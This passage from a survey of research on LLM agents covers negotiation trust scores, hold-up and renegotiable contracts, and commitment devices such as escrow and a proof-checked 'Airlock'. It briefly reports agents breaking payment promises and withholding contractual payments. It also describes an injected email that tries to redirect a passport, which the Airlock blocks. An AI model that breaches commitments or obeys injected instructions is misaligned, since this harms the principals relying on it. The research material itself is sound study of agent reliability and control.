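An accurate judgment of a partner is useful only if the agent acts on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies judging partners and acting on those judgments separately. It uses TASMAN, a simulation in which the same five parties negotiate twenty times in a row and one of them secretly wants every negotiation to fail.

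Each negotiation covers five issues, such as a project's budget or location, with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible packages. Only seven to ten meet the minimum demands of all four honest parties. In each round one party proposes a package and the others vote. A package needs four of the five votes, counting the proposer's, and the talks fail after fifteen rounds without a deal. From one negotiation to the next, an agent keeps only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others.

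Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which had room to improve. The other versions they tried either often accepted packages below their own minimum or already reached agreement more than 94% of the time.

The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth negotiation, they gave it the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments in the setting with two hard bargainers among the honest parties. But this knowledge alone didn't produce significantly more agreements. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal when agents used the beta rule explained below. The advice covered how to interpret the scores and use them in proposals and votes.

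| What agents received | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 53.0% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 35.5% |
| Scores and advice | 50.5% | 46.0% | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Advice, every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Advice, random scores | 46.5% | 33.5% | 46.5% | 55.5% |

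The largest improvement was 23 percentage points, for Grok with one hard bargainer. Advice alone didn't produce this gain, because uninformative scores were not significantly better than no scores (last two rows). Grok needed both accurate scores and instructions for using them. Gemini judged the others more accurately when it could choose its own criteria, but it benefited less, gaining at most 16 points. Advice made no significant difference to how often Gemini reached agreement.

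To test whether advice improved how agents used scores, not just the scores themselves, Sarker and colleagues gave advised Grok agents the scores that unadvised ones had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66% using the beta rule, and by 16.5 and 28 points using two other scoring methods. The scores were the same, so the improvement came from how the agents used them. With two hard bargainers, the gains were 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

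The voting rule explains why a saboteur does so much damage. If it votes no, a package needs the support of all four honest parties. A hard bargainer that holds out for something better may then block the deal while believing that its vote is only one of several. When there were two hard bargainers and Gemini agents had trust scores, a holdout like this blocked the deal in around 90% of the failed negotiations. The party that blocked the deal had usually identified the saboteur, but its private reasoning showed in only 0.8% of cases that it knew its vote was decisive.

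### Turning conduct into a score

The beta rule, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, calculates trust from counts of good and bad conduct. In Sarker and colleagues' version, the language model does only the counting. Keeping a commitment counts as good. Raising a conflicting objection without explanation, after the others have dealt with the first one, counts as bad. Bargaining firmly doesn't count either way. A program then calculates

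trust = (P + 1)/(P + N + 2),

where P is the running total of good evidence and N the running total of bad evidence. Each negotiation adds one unit, divided between P and N in proportion to the acts counted. Before adding it, the program multiplies both old totals by 0.9 so that older evidence gradually matters less. The formula gives the average of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability.

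Suppose the bakery's agent uses this rule to score the mill over three negotiations.

| Negotiation | Acts counted | P | N | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 good, 1 bad | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2 bad | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 4 good | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

In the second negotiation, for example, P falls from 0.75 to 0.675 because nothing good happened, and N becomes 0.9 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.225. Trust is then 1.675/3.9, or about 0.43.

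The rule was the most dependable of the three methods Sarker and colleagues compared, identifying the saboteur in more than 89% of assessments with each model. With a rubric of five set measures, Grok did better than with the rule, but Gemini did worse. When the models chose their own criteria, Gemini did better than Grok.

But a party can exploit a score like this. After a very long clean record, its trust score is about 0.92. One entirely bad negotiation lowers the score only to 0.83, and it takes seven in a row to bring it below 0.5. Cripps and colleagues found the same weakness in reputations generally.

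Small breaches can also go unnoticed in a trust score when most conduct is good. If an agent counted each payment as one act, a customer that always withheld one payment in six, as GPT-5.6 Sol typically did in ContractSim, would eventually have a score of about 0.78. This is within the range of 0.75 to 0.80 that honest parties ended with in the negotiation experiment. A marketplace could avoid this problem by treating a contract with any deliberate breach as wholly bad, but it would then have to decide which breaches were deliberate.

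### Forming, reading and acting on a reputation

Reputations formed easily in these experiments. Agents identified the saboteur quickly, and a simple formula did about as well as a language model's own judgment. Tewolde and colleagues removed most of the difficulty of forming reputations by giving their agents complete and accurate histories within the three-round limit, but reputation still supported little cooperation. Forming reputations may be harder outside the laboratory, where cheats can change names and invent good feedback.

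Agents had more trouble reading a record. They recognized and responded to a recent defection, but longer, more detailed histories didn't reliably help them, while written verdicts did. A marketplace that wants agents to use its records might therefore do better to publish a short judgment with reasons than a full transaction log, as long as traders can trust whoever writes the judgment.

The agents failed most clearly at acting on what they knew. The strongest evidence is Sarker and colleagues' swap of scores, in which Grok reached many more agreements with the same information once it had instructions for using it. The effect was clear in only one of two settings, and the same instructions helped Gemini little. Gemini ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74% to 94% of the votes in which it blocked a deal, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. A principal can tell its agent what to do at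 each level of trust, such as refusing to prepay a supplier that scores below 0.5, but it should test whether the agent follows the instruction.

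## Experiments: contract terms that can be reopened

In the contract experiments so far, agents could not change the terms once they had signed. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested what happens when one side can. They used a one-off sale that creates the same hold-up problem the bakery faced with a silo that fits only one mill's trucks.

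In one scenario, a supplier sells a seawater treatment unit to an aquarium. Before the sale, the supplier can adapt the unit to fit connectors built into the aquarium's tank walls. Adapting it costs the supplier $8,000, which it can't recover, and raises the unit's value to the aquarium by $12,000, from $10,000 to $22,000, so the two sides together gain $4,000. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. The aquarium can see whether the supplier has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so the contract can't tie the price to it. Amounts below without a dollar sign are in thousands of dollars.

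### Solving the game from the end

Without a contract, the buyer looks at the finished unit and names a price, which the seller accepts or refuses. The seller has no other customer, so refusing never earns it more than accepting. The buyer therefore offers 0, or 1 if it thinks the seller would turn down 0, whether or not the seller has adapted the unit. Adapting costs the seller 8 and doesn't raise the price, so the seller doesn't adapt.

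A fixed price of 15 doesn't help. The seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts, so it avoids the cost of adapting. The buyer would then pay 15 for a unit worth 10, so it refuses to sign.

An option works better. It lets the buyer decide whether to buy at 15 after seeing the unit, with no sale otherwise. The buyer will pay 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10. By adapting, the seller secures the sale and earns 15 − 8 = 7.

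Now suppose the buyer can let the option lapse and then offer its own price. The buyer can then get the adapted unit for 0 or 1, so it won't pay 15, and a seller that foresees this won't adapt. The table assumes the buyer offers 0 whenever it sets the price.

| Terms | Seller and buyer earn, if adapted | Seller and buyer earn, if not | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | Seller doesn't adapt |
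| Fixed price of 15 | 7, 7 | 15, −5 | Buyer doesn't sign |
| Binding option at 15 | 7, 7 | 0, 0 | Seller adapts |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | Seller doesn't adapt |

The binding option depends on the threat of no sale at any other price. This threat has the same weakness as the grim trigger. Once the option has lapsed, a sale at 1 leaves both sides better off than no sale, because the seller loses 7 instead of 8 and the buyer gains 21. If they can make a new deal, they will, so the buyer has no reason to pay 15.

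A buyer gets 7 under the binding option at a price of 15, but 10 with no contract and an unadapted unit, so it might not want to bind itself. An option price of 11 would solve this by giving the buyer 11 and the seller 3. In the experiment, a party that refuses the contract gets nothing, so the buyer doesn't have this reason to refuse an option at 15.

### When a renegotiable contract still protects an investment

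Whether a contract can protect an investment despite renegotiation depends largely on whose payoff the investment raises. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) studies a seller that can lower its own production costs. Suppose a mill has a contract to deliver ten tonnes of flour at a fixed price, and a new machine would save it $100 a tonne. If renegotiation fails, the mill can insist on delivering all ten tonnes, so it can count on saving $1,000.

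The efficient amount of flour may turn out to be more or less than ten tonnes. If it is fourteen tonnes, the machine saves $1,400, but the mill has to bargain over the last four tonnes. With an even split, the mill keeps $1,200 of the saving and loses $200, which Edlin and Reichelstein call a holdup tax. If it is six tonnes, the machine saves only $600, but the mill gains $800 from it because the bakery must buy out the mill's right to deliver ten. The extra $200 is a breach subsidy. When both amounts are equally likely, the tax and the subsidy cancel out, and the mill has the right incentive to buy the machine.

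Adapting the treatment unit raises the buyer's payoff instead. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call this a cooperative investment. They show that if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, no contract does better than having none and bargaining after the investment is made. That bargaining often gives the seller too little to justify adapting. If the two sides split the value of the unit evenly, adapting brings the seller an extra 6 but costs 8. The seller would need at least two-thirds of the value to make adapting worthwhile.

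An investment can also help both sides. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* considers an investor that would get some value from the asset it improves. This value strengthens the investor's position in a later renegotiation. For example, if another aquarium would pay 9 for the adapted unit, the buyer would have to offer at least 9, and the seller would recover its cost.

Hausch and Che's result also depends on what happens when talks fail. In Yao and colleagues' game, the buyer permanently gives up the option before making its own offer. *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities* (Watson and Wignall, 2010) lets the buyer use the option after talks fail. The seller can then turn down an offer of 1, knowing that the buyer will still want a unit worth 22 at a price of 15. An option can therefore protect even a cooperative investment if the buyer takes the step that completes the trade.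 In Watson and Wignall's example, a client decides whether to put a designer's new logo on its website. If the seller takes the last step, as when an advertising agency puts up a billboard, Hausch and Che's pessimistic result can still hold.

If an option stays open indefinitely, the buyer may wait for a better price. Suppose an unadapted unit is worthless and bargaining would give the buyer three-quarters of the 22, or 16.5. Buying now at 15 gives it 7, so if it expects a new price next period, it will wait whenever δ is at least about 0.42. But if neither side expects a new price, the buyer does best to buy at once. Watson and Wignall show that the parties can make buying today always better than waiting by setting an option price that falls slowly, eventually to zero.

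*Simple efficient contracts in complex environments* (Evans, 2008) uses these multiple outcomes. The parties can plan to settle on one that favors the seller if it invested, and on one that is worse for the seller if it didn't. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* (Lyon, 2004) also defends option contracts, using a different model of the wasteful threats buyers make to improve their bargaining position.

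### What people did

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, ran a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. Sellers and buyers played for money, with the same numbers in euros. The table compares their results with those of Yao and colleagues' main experiment, showing the share of all pairs in which both sides took part and the seller adapted.

| Terms | People | Agents |
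|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | 67.2% | 0% |
| Binding option at 15 | 90.9% | 100% |

Sellers invested far more than the theory predicts, even without a contract. They may have expected buyers to be fair, but that doesn't easily explain why the renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5% to 67.2%. With or without the option, the buyer can set the price after the seller has invested, so a buyer who cares about the seller's payoff should offer the same amount.

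Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract served as a reference point, an idea that the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008. On this account, a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A seller whose contract names 15 may feel cheated by an offer of 5 and refuse it, even though refusing costs money. A buyer who expects this will offer more, so adapting becomes less risky.

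Hoppe and Schmitz say only that their finding "might be attributed" to reference points, and other evidence for the idea is less clear. Hart and two colleagues tested it in another experiment by looking for shading, which means performing grudgingly when a deal seems unfair. Erlei and Reinhold later ran their own version and found substantially different shading. Their results also depended on whether buyers chose the type of contract or the experimenters imposed it, which may mean that sellers infer something about a buyer's intentions from the buyer's choice.

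### What agents did

Yao and colleagues ran the game with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They wrote 96 scenarios from 32 lines of business and tripled all the amounts in half of them. In the prompts, they told each agent to maximize its principal's profit, gave it the full rules and payoffs, and said that the two sides would never meet again. Each agent could see its partner's moves but not its partner's reasons.

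Sellers adapted in all 288 games with a binding option. They never adapted in the 864 games that had a renegotiable option or no contract, including the no-contract games that mentioned 15 as a commonly quoted price. Under the fixed price, every seller signed and every buyer refused. One Claude seller explained that, whether or not it adapted, the buyer would gain by declining the renegotiable option and offering about 0, so adapting would cost 8 and bring in nothing.

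Further variants removed the instruction to maximize profit, replaced the payoff formulas with a description in business language, dropped the sentence saying that the deal was a one-off, stopped asking for written reasons, had agents act through software tools, and paired DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol. Across the main games and all these variants, including the games that mentioned 15 as a usual price, 5,194 sellers reached the decision with no contract or with a renegotiable option. Only two adapted. One was a DeepSeek seller that expected the buyer to pay the full 22, but the buyer offered 1 and the seller lost 7.

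These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one phrase in the prompt. But they mostly removed text from the prompt, and none added a sentence asking agents to treat a partner fairly or telling them to expect future business. Sajja and colleagues found that telling agents to expect future business greatly reduced breaches of contract. In every version of the prompt, the agents also represented a firm in sales or procurement, a role that may itself suggest hard bargaining.

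The comparison with people is rough because Hoppe and Schmitz's participants used a different interface, had different incentives, and played for themselves. People bargaining for an employer might have been tougher.

### What a buyer would have paid

Sellers almost never adapted without a binding option, so the games could not show whether they were right to expect buyers to pay little for an adapted unit. To check, Yao and colleagues told new buyer agents that the seller had adapted and asked for their decisions. The sellers' pessimism was justified, since none of the buyers used the renegotiable option or offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22.

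A new agent has no history with the seller, so the researchers also continued the conversations of buyers that had already agreed to trade. GPT-6.1 Sol still offered almost nothing. Claude offered at least 8 for an adapted unit in 11 of 64 cases without a contract, but in only 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. If the contract had worked as a reference point, it should have made such offers more common. On average, adapting raised a buyer's offer by at most 1.43, so adapting still didn't pay for the seller.

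The reference-point account also predicts that sellers will reject insulting offers. Yao and colleagues told seller agents that they had adapted and that the buyer was offering a price of either 1 or half the cost of adapting. All 768 accepted. The sellers reasoned that they had already spent the money and that even a low price was better than none.

There was one faint sign of resentment. When agents gave no written reasons, Claude sellers rejected 21 of 65 offers of 0 under the renegotiable option, but only 2 of 96 without a contract. A seller loses nothing by rejecting 0, and a buyer can avoid the risk by offering 1, so such rejections could hardly protect an investment. When agents had to give written reasons, sellers rejected none of the 28 offers of 0 under the option.

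### Working out the game or following a rule

An agent could make all the right choices with the original numbers without working out the game. It might adapt whenever the option price is higher than the cost of adapting, or whenever the option price is higher than the value of the unadapted unit, which means the buyer won't buy without the adaptation. It might also simply remember that options protect investments. All of these rules give the correct answer when the option price is 15.

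Yao and colleagues therefore chose new numbers for which the rules fail. Under a binding option, adapting is profitable only if the price is above both the cost and the unadapted value, and below the adapted value. The table gives examples from their 32 sets of numbers, with the original game in the top row.

| Cost | Unadapted value | Adapted value | Option price | Adapt if price exceeds cost | Adapt if price exceeds unadapted value | Most profitable choice |
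|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 22 | 15 | Adapt | Adapt | Adapt |
| 8 | 14 | 42 | 10 | Adapt | Don't | Don't |
| 30 | 17 | 63 | 21 | Don't | Adapt | Don't |
| 8 | 14 | 42 | 44 | Adapt | Adapt | Don't |

If the option price is 10 and an unadapted unit is worth 14 to the buyer, the buyer will buy it anyway, so the seller has no reason to spend 8 on adapting it. If the price is 21 and the cost is 30, a seller who adapts the unit makes the sale but loses 9. If the price is 44, the buyer won't buy even an adapted unit.

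GPT-6.1 Sol sellers refused to sign any contract with a price below their costs, so the researchers couldn't see whether they would adapt under one. The researchers reran those games and told the agents that both firms had already signed. In total, 185 sellers reached a decision in which adapting would have lowered their profit, and 184 of them didn't adapt. The exception was a Claude seller that expected the parties to renegotiate a price that was too high, although the contract ruled that out. Every seller adapted at the prices where adapting was profitable.

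This is good evidence that the agents compared the consequences of their choices rather than applying either rule. Their problem was easy, though, because the prompt gave them every value and cost. A real supplier often has to guess what its customer would gain.

### When the seller names the price

Sellers might also have followed a rule of never adapting unless a contract fixed the price in advance. That rule fits the results without a contract and with the renegotiable option, where the buyer always set the price. Yao and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the seller make the final offer.

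The results reversed. Without a contract, all 192 sellers adapted and asked for 21 or 22, which every buyer accepted. With the renegotiable option, none of the 192 adapted. If a seller had adapted, the buyer would have used its right to buy at 15, leaving the seller with 7. By not adapting, the seller could ask for 9 or 10 and pay no costs.

In this case, the option meant to encourage investment prevented it, because it capped the seller's price for an adapted unit without affecting the price of an ordinary one. The seller's profit fell from 13 or 14 to 9 or 10, and the buyer still ended up with almost nothing. An option that protects a weak seller can therefore discourage a strong one from investing.

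Investment happened without a contract when the same party paid for it and set the price. This suggests having the party that sets the price pay for the investment, where the work allows it. If the aquarium could adapt the unit itself for 8 and would set the price anyway, it would spend 8 to gain 12.

### If the parties will trade again

Yao and colleagues' experiment shows that when nothing restrains the buyer after the sale, a principal can't rely on a renegotiable option to protect money that its agent spends on one customer. A binding option did protect that money, but the rules of the game made it binding. The experiment doesn't show whether two firms could make such an option binding in practice, which depends on how they design the commitment.

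Renegotiation in the game was also limited to a single offer, which the seller could only accept or refuse, and neither side could send messages. Yao and colleagues cite Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, who found that promises and threats reduce hold-up between people.

The contract could also pay for the adaptation directly if the seller could prove that it had adapted the unit. Without proof, paying the seller 8 in advance would not work, because the seller could keep the money and deliver an ordinary unit. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, work out what the parties must be able to prove for such a contract to survive renegotiation.

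Future business would give the buyer a reason to pay. Suppose the two firms trade a new unit every period, and the buyer informally promises 9 for each adapted one. If it breaks the promise, the seller never adapts again, and the buyer gets 10 a period from unadapted units. Keeping the promise gives it 22 − 9 = 13. Breaking it saves 9 once and costs 3 in every later period, so the buyer pays if

9 ≤ 3δ/(1−δ),

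which means δ must be at least 0.75. A promise of 15 would fail however patient the buyer was, because paying 15 leaves it with 7 a period, less than it gets from unadapted units. As with the grim trigger, a fine owed to the seller would be a safer threat than stopping for good.

*Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem* finds that a fixed-price contract that is worthless in a one-off sale can sometimes support more investment when the parties deal repeatedly and combine it with an informal promise. In other cases, they do better with the promise alone. Which is better depends largely on how the investment would change the price they reached by renegotiating.

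## Designs for commitments that an agent cannot break

Two firms that want a binding option like the one in Yao and colleagues' experiment need more than their own promises to enforce it. They could use a rule that transfers money according to what each side does, a program that holds a deposit, a gate that blocks forbidden actions, or a decision rule that each side can read before it acts. Each of these makes the firms rely less on each other and more on whoever runs it.

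### Payments that make honesty profitable

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed formal contracts for programs that learn by trial and error. One program offers a contract, and any of the others can veto it. If all accept, the contract moves reward between them depending on what they do. The programs can still take any action, so they cannot break the contract, but some actions now bring them less reward.

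Their opening example is the mill's game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. Under the contract, a defector pays the other side 1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other side does, as with the payment of 2 in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. Any payment above 1 has the same effect.

Their main theorem covers games in which everyone can see the full state of play. If one party makes the only proposal and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff.

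The mill's game shows why. Without a contract each side gets 1, and full cooperation is worth 4 in total. The bakery won't sign for less than 1, so the mill can't get more than 3 from any contract it proposes. It can get exactly 3 by proposing heavy fines for any departure from cooperation and charging the bakery 1 to sign. The bakery would then be indifferent between signing and refusing, but no equilibrium can include a refusal, because the mill could always get it to sign by cutting the charge slightly, and there is no smallest cut. Any contract that produced less than full cooperation would leave the mill with less than 3, so it wouldn't propose one.

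The party that proposes the contract therefore takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers to make the split fairer, though this might reduce the total gain. The contract must also identify who departed from the plan. For example, if a bad loaf could result from the supplier's cheap flour or the baker's carelessness, the loaf alone isn't enough to determine whom to fine.

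The result can fail when more than one party may propose. In Christoffersen and colleagues' example of a repeated game, one party keeps the right to propose only while it cooperates and its partner defects. Otherwise the right passes to the partner. Suppose the mill starts with the right. Full cooperation would pass the right to the bakery, so the mill instead proposes to ship proper flour while the bakery underpays, which is worth 3 a week in total instead of 4. The bakery accepts when δ is below 1/2.

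This example seems to work only if payments at signing are limited. With δ at 0.4, the wasteful contract is worth at most 2 to the mill. If the mill instead proposed full cooperation and charged for the right it was giving up, it would get 3 in the first week and 1 a week afterwards, worth about 3.67 today. The bakery would do as well as by refusing. Having several proposers is therefore a bigger problem when the parties can't pay each other at signing.

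Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in simulated games with two, four and eight learning programs. In one game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The contract for that game sets a payment for each piece of waste removed. In another game, cars can hold up an ambulance that loses 100 for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. With contracts, the programs nearly always earned more in total than when they learned separately or could only give each other gifts. In the harder games, they first had to practise under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each contract was worth. The researchers designed every contract, and the programs chose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste.

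The software that ran these games could see every action and move the rewards. Two firms would need someone they both trusted to observe what each had done and take money from the one that owed it.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

Language model agents can also negotiate the terms. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* using CT-Bench, a two-player board game. Each player crosses a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and gives up a chip of the square's colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player scores only by reaching the goal, which earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over.

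Without a contract, players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises. On average they failed to pay 32% of the time, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Some of the players who failed to pay may simply have run out of chips.

The experimenters then let players negotiate one of three kinds of binding contract before the first move.

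| Contract | What the players agree | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, in code | Which squares each will pay for | A program transfers the chip when the partner moves, and a player that can't pay scores 0 |
| Squares, in ordinary language | The same | A judge model rereads the negotiation each turn and decides whether the deal covers the move |
| Points, in code | How much of its 20-point prize each will give the other | A program transfers the points at the end |

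For the coded contracts, the judge model turned the conversation into code, which both players had to approve. The players therefore had to trust the judge, though with coded contracts they could check its work before it took effect. Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate.

The coded contract for squares raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with the coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the contract written in ordinary language.

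A binding agreement that covers only part of a job can discourage the informal cooperation needed for the rest. This was the unexpected reason the contract in ordinary language did badly. Both it and the coded contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but on these boards the players needed four between them, so they still had to make informal deals for the rest. They proposed about three further deals per game with the coded contract, but only 1.4 with the contract in ordinary language. When players with the ordinary-language contract turned down a deal, they nearly always gave that contract as the reason.

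Agents handled unequal bargaining positions poorly. On some boards, red could finish alone but blue needed help. The coded contract for squares raised blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to red's, though red should have been able to gain too. Suppose both can take a shortest route. Without a contract, red would earn 70 and blue nothing. If red covers one of blue's squares and blue covers two of red's, red gets 75 and blue gets 65. But red has to notice a route across blue squares that it couldn't have taken before. In about half of the contracts on these boards, the players just agreed to cover the same number of squares each.

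Contracts for points were often lopsided, with only one player due any points from the other on 39% of the unequal boards. Red did best there by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which was associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points.

The models were well behind the best available in 2026, and each played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board. Wyse and colleagues left repeated games and renegotiation to later work, so the results don't show what agents would do with a contract they could renegotiate mid-game.

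### Escrow and deposits

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes the simplest form of escrow for agents. One agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and release money. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and releases the payment.

The same method can help with the supplier whose costs jump. At the start of each period, the buyer pays the price of 10 into escrow, and the supplier adds a deposit. If the unit arrives by the deadline, the program pays both amounts to the supplier. Otherwise, it pays both to the buyer.

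At δ = 0.7, the supplier loses 6 by delivering in a high-cost period but protects future profits worth 4.67. It will therefore refuse to deliver unless refusing would also lose it a deposit of more than 1.33.

The supplier may want something in return for posting the deposit. At the outset, a deal it can walk away from is worth about 7.27 to it, but one that the deposit makes it keep is worth only 6.67. Raising the price from 10 to about 10.18 makes up the difference and cuts the required deposit to about 0.73. The average price is the same as with the surcharge for high-cost periods, but the parties don't have to agree on when costs are high.

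These deposits are large enough only if a refusal ends the relationship, but the buyer has good reason to take the supplier back. If the supplier expects that, it loses only the deposit by refusing. At a price of 10, the deposit must then exceed the whole loss of 6. This larger deposit works even if the buyer always forgives, because the program has already paid the money to the buyer, which gains nothing by returning it.

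If the program destroyed forfeited deposits, the supplier could pay the buyer a smaller sum to falsely confirm delivery, and both would be better off. If the buyer receives the deposit, it may falsely deny delivery. In either case, the program needs evidence that doesn't come from the parties.

A program can act only on what it can verify, and it can verify a computation much more easily than a delivery of flour. It can read a signed record from a weighbridge, but the signature shows only which device sent the reading, and the sacks may still contain the cheaper grade. Baxi (2026) accepts this limit in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, which proposes a marketplace for agents. Each contract in the marketplace has a set penalty and a test that a machine can run, which rules out open-ended creative work and exploratory research.

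A larger deposit can partly make up for weak evidence. The supplier that could save 3 by sending a cheap substitute would risk future profits of 8. If a test catches the substitute one time in three, adding a deposit of 1 raises the expected loss to (8 + 1)/3 = 3, which just matches the saving. No deposit would help if the test never caught the substitute. The test may also sometimes fail good deliveries, and an honest supplier would then lose its deposit.

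The parties must trust the program's code, the system that runs it and whoever supplies its data. Xu proposes the design but doesn't test it.

### Actions that need a proof

A deposit makes a breach expensive but doesn't prevent it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes a design intended to make some breaches impossible. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect what the contract protects only through a fixed set of tools. For each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock runs the action only after checking that the proof is correct.

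In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000. It may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a model that both sides chose in advance, and it may send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee.

Suppose the agent has already committed €900 and wants a hotel room that will cost at most €1,000, including fees. It must prove that €900 + €1,000 is no more than €2,000 and that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. In general, the proof must cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see and every result that the tool's description allows, including results partway through the action. Since things may change while the agent prepares the proof, the proof must also cover a set number of the Airlock's own steps in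 between.

In the example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the Airlock blocks the booking. A query then returns a rating of 5, and repeating the query returns the same recorded answer. Later, a malicious email contains an instruction to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It can block both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the trick, because no correct proof exists for either action. Once the agent proves that the trip is complete, the agency receives its €300 without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

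Ciliberto and colleagues prove, under four assumptions, that the contract's limits hold from its start until it closes, no matter what requests and proofs the agent submits, even if the agent is malicious.

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can actually do.
- The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own actions keep it in one.
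- The Airlock runs as specified.

The parties don't have to trust the agent or each other, and they can check which version of the Airlock's software is running before they sign. But they still have to trust the tool descriptions, and the terms may be badly chosen. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. A hotel could also write its description to win a good rating from the model.

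The theorem covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave chains of subcontracts and resource sharing among several agents to a second paper. They checked their mathematics in the proof language Lean, but haven't measured whether agents can find the proofs in time or finish useful work at a reasonable cost.

For a deal like the mill's, the larger limitation is that the Airlock can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act. If the mill's agent never asks to ship any flour, it violates none of these limits, and the bakery gets its money back but no flour. The design is therefore best at preventing breaches such as overspending or leaking a document. Deterring a supplier from stopping deliveries still requires a deposit or the prospect of future business. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that deposits could cover some failures, if reliable records can show that they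 happened.

### Programs that can read each other

Two parties can also commit themselves by showing each other how they will decide. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model of program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. Suppose the mill and the bakery both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both cooperate and get 2. If the mill submitted anything else, the bakery's program would defect, and the mill would get at most 1. They can therefore cooperate even if they will never deal with each other again.

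The rule of cooperating only with an identical program is older than Tennenholtz's article, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to R. Preston McAfee in 1984. The rule is fragile because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that they treat programs with the same behavior alike. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes another solution, in which a program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will too.

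Conditional promises can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each side's commitment depend on the other side's commitment, not on the action that results from it. For instance, a shop's price could depend on the text of its rival's advertisement, but not on the price the rival ends up charging.

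They illustrate the idea with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the payoffs from the mill example, hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice and sometimes better, so both spouses can hire flexible lawyers and cooperate.

Kalai and colleagues prove that with a rich enough set of such commitments, two players can reach any possible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Some of these outcomes need a shared lottery. Suppose each player gets 2 if both fight and nothing if neither does, but if only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, each averages 5. If they choose independently, with the same chance of fighting, each averages at most 3.125. The players can use commitments to run the toss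 so that neither can rig it.

Commitment through programs has the same weakness as the theory of repeated games: both allow many equilibrium outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. When several good outcomes exist, each side may commit to the one it prefers.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem with two assistants arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, no meeting takes place and both principals get nothing.

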